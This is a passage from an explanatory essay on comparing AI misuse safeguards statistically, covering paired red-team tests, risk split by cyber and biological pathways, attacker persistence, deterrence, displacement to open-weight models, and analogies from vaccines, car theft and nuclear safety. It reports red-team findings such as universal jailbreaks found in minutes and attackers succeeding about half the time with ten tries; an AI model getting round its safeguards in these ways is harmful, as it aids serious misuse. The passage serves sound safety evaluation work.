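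A computer produces its random numbers in a fixed sequence that depends on a starting number, the seed. Running both options from the same seed gives them the same sequence, but the benefit soon fades in models that simulate every person individually, as Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. If a treatment saves one person's life, the simulation needs extra random numbers for that person's later life. Every number after that point is used for a different purpose in the two runs, which changes the luck of people who have no connection to the person saved.

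Klein and colleagues solved this by giving every type of decision its own sequence of random numbers and matching the numbers to particular people and dates. They tested the method on a simulated population of 100,000, in which some mothers received treatment to prevent deadly bleeding after childbirth. To estimate the deaths prevented with the same precision, the new method needed 38 times fewer runs than the shared seed when 10% of mothers received treatment, and three times fewer when 90% did. With the shared seed alone, some runs showed more deaths with the treatment than without it, which never happened with the new method.

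Matching the random numbers helps less as the two simulated worlds become less alike. In a model of HIV prevention, doing so reduced the runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 over five years, but only 1.4 over fifty, by which time the programme had affected most of the population. In some applications, the gains are small from the start. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025), on scheduling aircraft at runways, reports that common random numbers reduced the variance by 10.2%.

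Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the condition for a gain. If the results under two options have similar variances and a correlation of ρ across seeds, then *r* paired runs are as informative as about

r / (1 − ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.9, 44 paired runs are worth 440 independent ones. With no correlation, pairing makes no difference, and with a negative correlation it makes the comparison worse.

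Sharma tried this on a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error. He trained the government with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 random seeds for each. In one version, where the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave a 95% interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, so the direction of the effect was unclear. Subtracting the results seed by seed used the same runs and gave the same average effect, but narrowed the interval to between a fall of 0.052 and a fall of 0.027.

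The correlations in this experiment ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma suggests that each seed steered the government towards one of a few broad tax regimes, and that adding a basic income changed the details without changing the regime. Other simulators may behave differently, especially if the seed controls different things under the two options or fails to control important sources of chance. Researchers can check by calculating the correlation from a few paired runs before relying on it.

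### Testing two safeguards on the same requests

Developers can apply the same reasoning when they arrange the tests that measure the shares removed. If one red team tests A and another tests B, the safeguard with the less skilled team may look better than it is. If the same people try the same requests against both, a skilled tester or an easy request lowers both scores. The method of Clymer and colleagues scores every answer, so the developer can subtract one safeguard's score from the other's for each tester and request.

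Suppose the tests suggest that A removes 0.60 of the risk, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and that B removes 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The errors roughly follow a bell curve. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.12² + 0.15²) = 0.192

A's lead of 0.25 is 1.30 times as large, which makes the chance that A is better about 90%. If using the same testers and requests gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation becomes

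√(0.12² + 0.15² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.15) = 0.124

The lead is now 2.02 standard deviations, and the chance that A is better rises to about 98%. The developer's risk of picking the worse safeguard has fallen from about 10% to 2%, although each share is as uncertain as before. To achieve the same with separate teams, the developer would need about 2.4 times as much testing, assuming that all the error comes from the limited number of testers and requests. (Pairing would not help to show that A alone removes more than some fixed share, because a fixed threshold has no error in common with A.)

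The correlation is likely to be positive, but it could be negative if the testers who do well against one safeguard tend to do badly against the other. At −0.3, the chance that A is better would be 87%, slightly lower than with separate teams. Testers may also improve with practice, which would put whichever safeguard they face second at a disadvantage. The developer can balance this by having half of them start with A and half with B.

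Tests of AI models suggest that positive correlations are common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard. The calculation is particularly simple when answers are either right or wrong, because questions that both models get right or both get wrong have no bearing on which is better. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared pairs of classifiers that detect harmful prompts by counting the prompts that only one of the two classified correctly. On one dataset, only Mamba-GPU was right on 554 prompts, and only WildGuard was right on 83.

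Significance tests are valid here because each additional prompt gives new information about how the classifiers behave, but the tests do not always show which classifier is better. *OSGuard* (2026) compared AI models as guards that judge whether another AI's actions on a computer are safe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more accurate than GPT 5.1 by 16.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 points either way. GPT 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 points, but the interval was 6.2 points either way, so the tests could not show which of those two was better.

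Paired tests also provide little evidence when nearly every attack fails. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) ran the same attacks on AI agents with and without a protective layer of software. In 13 of 15 settings, the protection significantly reduced the number of successful attacks. But where only one or two attacks in 70 had succeeded without protection, there was almost nothing left to prevent. A developer choosing between two very strong safeguards could have the same problem and need harder requests, or many more of them, to find cases where the safeguards differ.

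The number of requests can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If five testers make 40 requests each, the 200 results are not 200 independent observations, since one tester's unusual approach may affect 40 of them. The developer should allow for differences between testers when calculating the uncertainty, and may gain more from recruiting a sixth tester than from having the original five make more requests.

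Choosing among several safeguards requires a further correction. Six safeguards form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of producing a false winner, the chance of at least one false winner would be 54%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examined this problem with six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions, and found that claims about which model was better held up only if the analysis both paired the answers and corrected for the number of comparisons.

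## When a shared uncertainty can still change the ranking

An uncertain quantity can be the same for two options and still determine which is better, as the exchange rate did when one car dealer added a fixed fee in euros.

The risk scale K cancelled in the earlier examples because each safeguard removed a fixed share of it, whatever K consisted of. Real safeguards work better against some attacks and attackers than others. A classifier may block most requests for help with cyberattacks but miss many about biology, and an identity check may stop an impatient attacker but only delay a patient one. So the share of K that each safeguard removes depends on which kinds of attacks and attackers make up K.

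### The general condition

Divide K into parts, such as cyber risk and biological risk, or the risk from amateurs and the risk from professionals. Part j has a size K_j, which is unknown but cannot be negative. Safeguard A removes a share e_Aj of that part and safeguard B removes e_Bj. A's lead, the difference in risk removed, is the sum over all parts:

Σ K_j × (e_Aj − e_Bj)

Safeguard A is at least as good as safeguard B, whatever the sizes of the parts, if and only if A removes at least as large a share of every part as B does.

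If A removes at least as large a share of every part as B does, every bracket is zero or positive. Every K_j is too, so the sum cannot be negative and B cannot be better. But if A removes a smaller share of even one part, i, then B is better when all the risk lies in that part, because the sum is then K_i × (e_Ai − e_Bi), which is negative.

Decision theorists call an option that does at least as well on every criterion *dominant*. *Qualitative Decision Methods for Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Agrawal, 2015) describes methods for ranking options when the importance of each criterion is known only roughly. Agrawal notes that rankings based on numerical weights are often very sensitive to those weights, and that decision-makers may not want to commit to precise ones. In a comparison of safeguards, the weights are the sizes K_j, which nobody can state precisely.

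Adding up the parts also assumes that they don't affect each other. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) examines when an option that is better on each objective must be better overall, and gives the example of a winter holiday in the Caribbean, which beats one in Siberia on both warmth and distance. This inference requires a kind of independence between objectives. For safeguards, the inference would fail if attackers who met a strong defence on one pathway moved to another, because the sizes K_j would then differ between A and B.

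A safeguard that does worse on one part of the risk can still be the safer choice. If A removes 30 percentage points more than B of every part except one, and 10 points less of that one, B is better only if that part is more than three times as large as all the others combined. A developer may be able to rule that out without a good estimate of any part.

### Cyber risk and biological risk

Suppose A removes 70% of cyber risk and 20% of biological risk, while B removes 40% of each. A's lead is

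0.3 × K_cyber − 0.2 × K_bio

which is positive when biological risk is less than 1.5 times cyber risk.

| Cyber risk, per year | Biological risk, per year | A removes | B removes | Better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million | $80 million | $60 million | A |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $800 million | $600 million | A |
| $100 million | $150 million | $100 million | $100 million | Equal |
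| $100 million | $300 million | $130 million | $160 million | B |

The total risk does not affect the ranking. Both risks are ten times larger in the second row than in the first, and A is still better. The ranking does depend on the mix of risks, and A removes more risk than B as long as biological risk makes up less than 60% of the total.

The developer therefore needs to know only whether the ratio of biological to cyber risk is above or below 1.5. Suppose its best guess is that biological risk is a twentieth of cyber risk, with a 90% range that extends by a factor of ten either way, from 0.005 to 0.5. That whole range is below 1.5, and if the uncertainty is lognormal, the probability that A is better is about 99%. If the best guess were instead that the two risks are equal, with the same uncertainty, the probability would fall to about 61%. A very rough estimate is enough in the first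 case because the best guess is so far below 1.5.

Comparing the two risks also requires a common unit. Suppose cyber risk is $10 billion a year and biological risk is 2,000 deaths a year. A is better if the developer values preventing a death at less than $7.5 million, and B is better above that. This value is the same for both safeguards, but it can change their ranking because it multiplies only the biological part. It would not affect the ranking if A removed at least as large a share of both risks as B does.

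Tests suggest that such uneven protection is common. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that safeguards had improved much more against biological misuse than against other kinds. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a general weakness in one leading system's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one in another system released six months later. Developers sometimes add a monitor for only one category of request, and categories with few legitimate uses may be easier to block without turning away honest users.

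Some safeguards can act on only one pathway. In October 2026, AISI reported on filtering the training data of protein models that anyone can download. It found the filtering effective and selective, though not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Such a filter would not reduce cyber risk. It may also reduce the risk from people who use the model unmodified more than the risk from people who can retrain it, so its value also depends on the mix of attackers.

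That mix is hard to guess from general principles. Murray and colleagues studied nine cyber scenarios and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-skilled or highly skilled attackers more.

An average test score can hide the problem because it reflects the mix of requests in the test rather than the mix of risks in the world. If half the test requests concern cyberattacks and half concern biology, A scores 45% and B scores 40%. If three quarters concern biology, A scores 32.5% and B still scores 40%, so the developer's choice of questions determines which safeguard ranks higher. Publishing separate results for each type of risk avoids this. Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models, does so for chemical and biological misuse in its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, it put the chance that the safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini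 4 Neon fail in a single attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

### Attackers with different amounts of time

Differences between attackers can matter as much as differences between pathways. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, some attackers keep trying for longer than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that no attacker can succeed without the assistant, and that an attacker's chance of success is proportional to *useful days*, the number of days the attacker's progress would have taken with an unprotected assistant.

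An identity check costs every attacker 30 days at the start and nothing afterwards. A classifier makes every step take twice as long. (In the model's notation, the time to get past the safeguard, E(r), is 30 days for the identity check however many requests the attacker makes, and r/Q for the classifier.) An attacker with T days to spend is left with T − 30 useful days by the identity check, or none if T is below 30, and with T/2 by the classifier. The identity check leaves fewer useful days when

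T − 30 < T/2, or T < 60

so it is the better safeguard against anyone with less than 60 days to spend.

| Days the attacker can spend | Useful days with the identity check | Useful days with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 50 |

If some attackers have 40 days and the rest have 100, the ranking depends on how common each type is. If q is the proportion with 40 days, the average attacker has 10q + 70(1 − q) useful days with the identity check and 20q + 50(1 − q) with the classifier. These are equal when q is two thirds. The identity check is better if more than two thirds of attackers have only 40 days, and the classifier is better if fewer do.

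Patient attackers account for more of the risk than their numbers suggest, because each is more likely to succeed. At the turning point, attackers with 40 days are two thirds of the total but account for only 44% of the risk from an unprotected assistant. The more patient third accounts for the other 56%.

Real figures on attackers' time are scarce. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on a study of terrorism in the United States from 1980 to 2016, in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable information on timing. A quarter of those involved up to 20 days of planning, a quarter 21 to 95 days, a quarter 96 to 285 days, and a quarter longer. At least half therefore involved more than 60 days of planning.

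If attackers on AI assistants had the same amounts of time, the classifier would be better under the assumptions above, even if each quarter had the time that most favours the identity check (20, 30, 96 and 286 days). In that case, the identity check would leave attackers an average of about 80 useful days, and the classifier would leave them 54.

Zhang also cites cyberattack figures from a 2026 report by the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stayed inside a network before anyone detected them. About 62% stayed 30 days or less. If attackers' time budgets matched these stays, the identity check would stop most attackers completely. But the classifier would remove more risk overall, because the roughly 12% who stayed longer than six months would have far more useful days under the identity check than under the classifier.

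Neither dataset measures how long a person would persist with an AI assistant, and Zhang treats both as rough proxies. The result for terrorists also relies heavily on the assumption that each extra useful day adds the same chance of success, even after many months. Uncertainty about the shape of this success curve is shared by both safeguards, but it can still eliminate the clear lead one has over the other. If progress instead stopped after 100 useful days, both safeguards would leave about 57 useful days on average, using the midpoint of each of the first three quarters and 286 days for the last.

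Developers can at least test whether a safeguard delays attackers by a fixed or a proportional amount of time. AISI found weaknesses that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested. Once an attacker has such a weakness, further requests take little extra time, so a classifier that seemed to slow every request may add only a fixed delay. The red team's results would then show a long wait followed by a rapid rise in the number of requests fulfilled. A test that ends before this rise could make the classifier look more effective against patient attackers than it is.

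### Repeated attempts

Vaccine researchers have studied a similar problem. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) distinguishes two ways a vaccine can be imperfect. An all-or-none vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. A leaky vaccine lowers everyone's chance of infection at each exposure, so people who are exposed many times get less protection overall.

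Suppose an unvaccinated person has a 10% chance of infection at each exposure. A leaky vaccine cuts this chance by 70%, while an all-or-none vaccine protects 60% of people completely. After one exposure, 3% of people given the leaky vaccine are infected, compared with 4% of those given the all-or-none vaccine. After 20 exposures, the figures are 46% and 35%. The ranking reverses at about ten exposures, even though both groups are exposed equally often.

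*Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) simulated an epidemic that would infect 90% of a population without a vaccine. Half the population received a vaccine with 60% efficacy before the epidemic began. Leaky and all-or-none vaccines slowed the early spread about equally, but by the end 63% of people had caught the disease with the leaky vaccine and 50% with the all-or-none vaccine. Across the simulations, the gap was generally larger for diseases that spread more easily. The all-or-none vaccine never did worse when efficacy was equal, so a reversal like the one in the previous example requires the leaky vaccine to start with an advantage.

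Results from real vaccination programmes are consistent with such reversals but do not prove them. *Certainty of success* compares two rotavirus vaccines. In countries with low child mortality, the first was 84% effective and the second 90%. In countries with high child mortality, the first was 57% effective and the second 45%. The article suggests that vaccines may work less well where people are exposed more often, but notes that many other differences between the countries could have contributed.

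The same distinction affects how to read a safeguard's failure rate. A rate of 6.2% per attempt could mean that 6.2% of harmful requests always get through and the rest never do, or that every request has a 6.2% chance of getting through on each attempt. After ten attempts at one request, the chance of at least one failure is still 6.2% in the first case, but 47% in the second if the attempts are independent. Compared with the second case, a rival safeguard that always fails on 10% of requests and never on the others would look worse after one attempt but much better after ten.

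The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes tests in which attackers used inputs designed to make a model disregard its safeguards. When they had ten tries, they still succeeded about half the time. Developers who compare safeguards should therefore allow as many attempts as a determined attacker would make, or report results for several numbers of attempts.

### More people looking for weaknesses

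A safeguard can also become less effective because other people are attacking it. Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can look for weaknesses after an assistant is released than before. Most of them may not want to cause serious harm, but an attacker can use any weaknesses they share.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that adding searchers keeps turning up more flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. The number of flaws found was proportional to the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many flaws. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, which suggests that newcomers found flaws others had missed. But popular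 programmes may have differed in other ways, such as having more software to search.

Suppose safeguard A removes 80% of risk when nobody knows of a general weakness in it, and none when somebody does, because discoveries spread quickly. Each searcher finds one such weakness per thousand years on average, and each weakness stays open for a year after it is found. If n people search independently, the chance that no known weakness is open at a given moment is about e^(−n/1000) (e ≈ 2.718). On average, A therefore removes 80% of risk multiplied by that chance. Safeguard B removes 40% of risk however many people search.

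| People searching | A's share removed | B's share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 40% |
| 693 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 40% |
| 5,000 | Less than 1% | 40% |

If all the searchers are attackers, their number affects the ranking because it lowers A's share. It also multiplies K, but that doesn't change the ranking. The number is the same whichever safeguard the developer chooses, so this problem is different from the one that arises when a safeguard discourages people from trying.

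The turning point also depends on how quickly the developer repairs weaknesses. If each one stays open for a month instead of a year, A remains better until about 8,300 people are searching. Clymer and colleagues propose correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. In their example simulation, a general weakness took three months to push the yearly risk above the permitted level, because attackers still needed time to make progress after gaining full access. A quick repair can therefore preserve more of A's value than the simple calculation suggests.

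### A test for changes in the ranking

A developer can check whether a shared factor matters by varying it and seeing whether A's lead changes sign:

1. Write A's lead as a formula, with every shared factor in it.
2. Move one factor from the lowest plausible value to the highest, using the same value for both safeguards each time, and note which safeguard is ahead.
3. Repeat this for the other factors, and then for combinations of them.

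If the lead never changes sign, uncertainty about these factors cannot change the ranking. If it does change sign, the developer needs to find out whether the true value is above or below the point where the change happens.

Checking only the lowest and highest values of a shared factor can miss a change in the ranking between them. Suppose again that progress stops after 100 useful days. The identity check is better than the classifier against attackers with 20 days, but the classifier is better against attackers with 100 or 150. Against attackers with 300 days, the two are equal. Checking the lowest and highest values is enough when the lead is a straight-line function of the factor, as it is for each K_j in the general formula.

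Varying one factor at a time can also miss a change in the ranking. In the example with two pathways, suppose the best guesses are $100 million for cyber risk and $60 million for biological risk, but cyber risk could be as low as $50 million and biological risk as high as $140 million. A stays ahead if only one of them reaches that extreme, but B is ahead if both do. The developer should then ask whether that combination is plausible. If the main uncertainty is how many people want to misuse the assistant at all, both risks will tend to be high or low together, which makes low cyber risk combined with high biological risk less likely.

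Lee and colleagues did this kind of search for a decision about who should get scarce vaccines. They simulated a population with two groups, one of them easier to infect but, in one version, less likely to infect others. They varied how easily the disease spread and how much the groups differed, and recorded which group it was better to vaccinate. They treated the choice as unimportant when it changed the vaccine's impact by less than one percentage point. For some of these values, the better choice depended on whether the vaccine was leaky or all-or-none.

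A margin like theirs is useful for safeguards too, since a change in the ranking matters little if the two options are almost equal on both sides of it. Where the stakes are larger, the developer can concentrate on the point where the ranking changes. To choose between the safeguards in the last table, it only needs evidence on whether more or fewer than about 700 people are looking for weaknesses, not a good estimate of the number. Its own user records and reports from outside researchers may be enough to tell.

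## When a safeguard changes the number of attackers or the harm they do

The number of attempts drops out of a comparison if it is the same under both options, but developers adopt some safeguards partly to change it. Someone who has to prove their identity before using an assistant may decide not to attempt an attack. Other measures, such as fixing vulnerable software before anyone attacks it, reduce the harm from attacks that still succeed.

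### Deterrence in the model of attackers' time

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that checks identities, bans accounts and has a human reviewer report the worst users to the authorities. They expect a banned novice to have trouble opening another account and to attract suspicion by trying. These measures could deter people from attacking at all, but the model fixes the number of attempts and changes only the time they take. Attackers in it can therefore give up early but never decide not to start. The simulation of a sudden failure also assumes that no extra people try when a general weakness becomes public.

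Ignoring deterrence makes safeguards look weaker than they are, which is cautious when deciding whether to release a model. But when comparing two safeguards, it penalizes whichever one deters more people, so it can rank the wrong one first.

### Why the baseline can still cancel

Write the risk scale K as N × p × D, for attempts a year, chance of success and harm per success. Safeguard A cuts the chance of success by 40%. Safeguard B cuts it by 30% and also deters 20% of attempts. The risk that remains is

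with A: N × 0.6p × D = 0.60 × K

with B: 0.8N × 0.7p × D = 0.56 × K

B is slightly better, whether N is 10 or 10,000. The number of attempts now differs between the options, but the original number still cancels because B multiplies it by 0.8 whatever it was. The same holds for the other factors. If a safeguard lowers attempts, success and harm by the proportions x, y and z, the remaining share of risk is (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z), which contains no baseline.

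The developer does have to estimate the share of attempts that B deters, put here at 20%. B is better if it deters more than one attempt in seven, since 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. If the developer's 90% range for the share deterred is 5% to 35%, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that B is better is about 73%. That is far from certain, but a better estimate of N would not make the comparison more certain.

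This cancellation fails if a safeguard deters a fixed number of people instead of a fixed proportion. If B always deters five people a year, it prevents a quarter of 20 attempts and leaves 52.5% of the risk. With 100 attempts, it prevents only a twentieth and leaves 66.5%, which is worse than A. B is better than A only below 35 attempts a year, so the developer would need to know roughly how large N is.

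Counting deterred people can also mislead, because the people who are easiest to deter may be the least dangerous. If the 20% whom B deters would have caused only 5% of the harm, B again leaves 66.5%. Something like this may happen with websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target with internet traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an international campaign by police and private companies against these sites. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research, *Taking Down Booters* (2025), argues that the campaign would succeed even if it only stopped teenagers and gamers from using the sites casually and left them serving more committed criminals. The number of customers could then fall much further than the damage. When comparing safeguards, x should therefore be the share of expected harm that the deterred people would have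 caused, not their share of attempts.

### Measures that limit the damage

Some measures strengthen society's defences instead of changing the assistant. Clymer and colleagues leave these out of their safety case but explain how they would enter the model. They would lower either *D*, the damage per success, or the chance of success both without the assistant and with an unprotected one. Their examples for cybersecurity are protecting critical infrastructure better and using AI to find and fix flaws quickly.

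A proportional cut in *D* cancels like any other, as long as the comparison covers only harm done with the assistant. But better defences also reduce H, the harm from attackers who use another company's model or no AI. H no longer drops out of the difference, as it did in the earlier examples, because it is no longer the same under both options.

Suppose safeguard A removes 40% of K, and a programme to repair software lowers the damage from every attack by 15%. A is clearly better if we count only K. If we count all the harm, the programme removes 15% of K + H, which is more than A removes when H is greater than about 1.7 times K. For example, if K is $100 million a year and H is $300 million, A prevents $40 million of harm and the programme prevents $60 million. The developer only needs to know roughly how large H is relative to K to choose between them, and can do this without a figure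 for either.

A developer that looks only at uplift, the harm its assistant adds, would undervalue the programme. In the first invented example, yearly risk was $50 million with the safeguarded assistant and $20 million without any assistant. A 15% cut lowers these to $42.5 million and $17 million. Uplift falls by $4.5 million, but the total harm people suffer falls by $7.5 million.

### Attackers who move to another model

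An attacker whom one assistant blocks may turn to another, an effect that criminologists call displacement. Let d be the share of blocked attackers who switch, and let r be their chance of success with the new model as a fraction of what it was before. The safeguard first prevents K × e of harm, but K × e × d × r of it then happens elsewhere. The risk removed is

K × e × (1 − d × r)

If d and r are the same for both safeguards, the last bracket cancels in the ratio. Even if 90% of the harm each one prevents comes back, a safeguard that stops 60% of the risk removes twice as much risk as one that stops 30%.

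But the values of d may well differ. Perhaps A is a strict identity check that turns people away on the first day, when they have nothing to lose by going elsewhere, while B is a classifier that slows down people who have already begun. Suppose that 80% of the attackers A blocks would switch to the other model, but only 10% of those B blocks would. The ranking then depends on how useful that model is.

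| Success with the other model, r | A removes | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 40.8% | 28.8% |
| 0.67 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% |

At r = 0.8, A is worse than B, although it looked twice as good. Tests of the assistant would still show 60% and 30%, because they record only what happens on the developer's own system. A developer that cares only about misuse of its own product would rank A first, while a regulator that counts all harm would rank B first.

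### Evidence from car theft and other crime

Criminologists have long asked whether prevention merely moves crime somewhere else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. Of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations, about 26% showed signs of displacement, and about 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the project's gains.

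These percentages count how often crime seemed to move, not how much of it moved, so they are not estimates of d. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers judged whether each result was consistent with displacement or its opposite, and it recommends the figures only as a general guide. The figures still make it unreasonable to assume that blocked offenders always go elsewhere.

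A study of car theft in Mexico measured how much one safeguard deterred thieves. Ford fitted some of its new models with Lojack, a hidden radio tracker that helps police recover a stolen car, but only in four states. Local advertising made the protected models known to everyone, including thieves. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%. The paper attributes this fall to deterrence because the tracker does nothing until the owner reports the car stolen.

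On average, thieves took 119 fewer protected cars a year and 22 more cars in the states without the programme, so displaced thefts offset 18% of the reduction. This 18% is d × r in the formula above. The extra thefts were of the same Ford models, and the study found no clear shift to other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for a particular car.

Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends, and did not use the unprotected states as a control group. If thieves move to the control group, thefts there rise and the programme looks more effective than it is. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would suggest that the trackers prevented 141 thefts a year, when the net reduction was 97. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by comparing misuse of a protected assistant with misuse of an unprotected rival. However,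 Gonzalez-Navarro's method could give a distorted result if something else changed when the trackers arrived and local trends did not capture it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that hidden car trackers in the United States were associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes hardly changed. Thieves could not tell which cars had a tracker, so a car with one was no less likely to be stolen than the car next to it, and the protection spread to everyone. The trackers' owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

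The same device displaced some crime when thieves could tell who had it, but also protected people without it when thieves could not tell. AI safeguards may differ in the same way. If only one company is known to use a strict check, attackers have a reason to choose another company, whereas reports to the police that any company might make could discourage misuse everywhere. But the Mexican figure of 18% is a poor guess for AI. A thief who wants parts for a Ford cannot get them from a different car, while a person looking for harmful help may be content with any model that is good enough, and can switch models from home.

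### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much switching matters depends on what else attackers can use. The obvious alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer cannot ban users or monitor what they do with their copies, and users can often undo its refusal training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks it received.

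Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

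In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, Barry compared a newer version, GLM-5.3, with closed models and found that open-weight models were still six to seven months behind. The lag in general ability is shorter, averaging about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The four-month lag amounts to eight points on Epoch AI's index of ability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

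*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, for 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and this lag at release determines how long attackers must wait for an ability to become freely available.

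A lag in months can be converted into an average value of r. Suppose a closed model has a new and dangerous ability, and the developer wants the safeguard that removes more risk over the model's first year. Until an open-weight model catches up, blocked attackers have no useful alternative, so r is 0. After that, r is 1. With a lag of six months, r averages 0.5 over the year, and in the example above A removes 36% of the risk and B removes 28.5%. With a lag of three months, r averages 0.75, and A removes 24% and B 27.8%. A removes more than B only if the lag is longer than four months.

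The published measurements fall on both sides of it. A lag of six or seven months on cyber tasks would favour A, while one of 64 days would favour B. The result also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year and that no rival company offers an equally capable closed model with weaker safeguards. Such a model would raise r from the start. For an attack that needs only the abilities of last year's models, r may already be close to 1.

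Some people doubt that freely available models have made much difference to harm so far. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 has reached the hacking ability that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, and that little public evidence of a drastic change followed GLM-5.3's release. He largely stood by this view after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws in October, but admitted he was nervous about it. His argument is an opinion based on a few weeks of news. If he is right, K is smaller than many people feared and both safeguards achieve less, but their ranking stays the same.

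None of these measurements gives d, because they compare what models can do, not what blocked attackers choose to do. SaferAI's cyber estimates don't give it either, because Murray and colleagues assume full access, which could come from getting past a closed model's safeguards or from modifying an open-weight model. Their results therefore don't distinguish people who switch models from people who stay.

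A developer's own records can show how many accounts it banned, but not whether their owners gave up or went to a competitor. They also don't cover people who saw the identity check and never signed up. When police seized denial-of-service sites, they replaced them with notices, and Vu and colleagues combined records of visits to these notices with traffic to other sites and millions of records of attacks. To estimate d in a similar way, AI companies would have to combine their records of banned users, and even then they couldn't track anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home.

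## What nuclear safety, toxicology and medicine show about relative estimates

AI companies have too few records of serious misuse to check whether relative estimates of their safeguards are better than absolute ones. Nuclear engineers, toxicologists and medical researchers have made both kinds of estimate for decades. Their experience suggests that a comparison can be much more certain than an absolute estimate, but can also be worse.

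### Two reactors that differ in one part

A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant lists the sequences of failures that could melt the reactor's core, estimates how often each would happen, and adds up those frequencies. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg doubted that such methods could ever give definitive answers about very rare events. But he thought that even an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten was often useful for comparing risks.

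Weinberg argued that the method is much more trustworthy when it compares two very similar reactors. Suppose reactor A has two auxiliary feedwater trains (backup sets of pumps and pipes that supply cooling water) and reactor B has only one. The ratio of their core-melt probabilities should be much more reliable than either probability, because it requires an estimate for only one subsystem, A's extra train.

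Suppose the main water supply fails *f* times a year and the first backup train then fails with probability *q*. If A's extra train fails with probability *x* when the first one has failed, the core melts in this way *f* × *q* times a year in B and *f* × *q* × *x* times a year in A. The shared factors *f* and *q* cancel, so the ratio of A's rate to B's is *x*.

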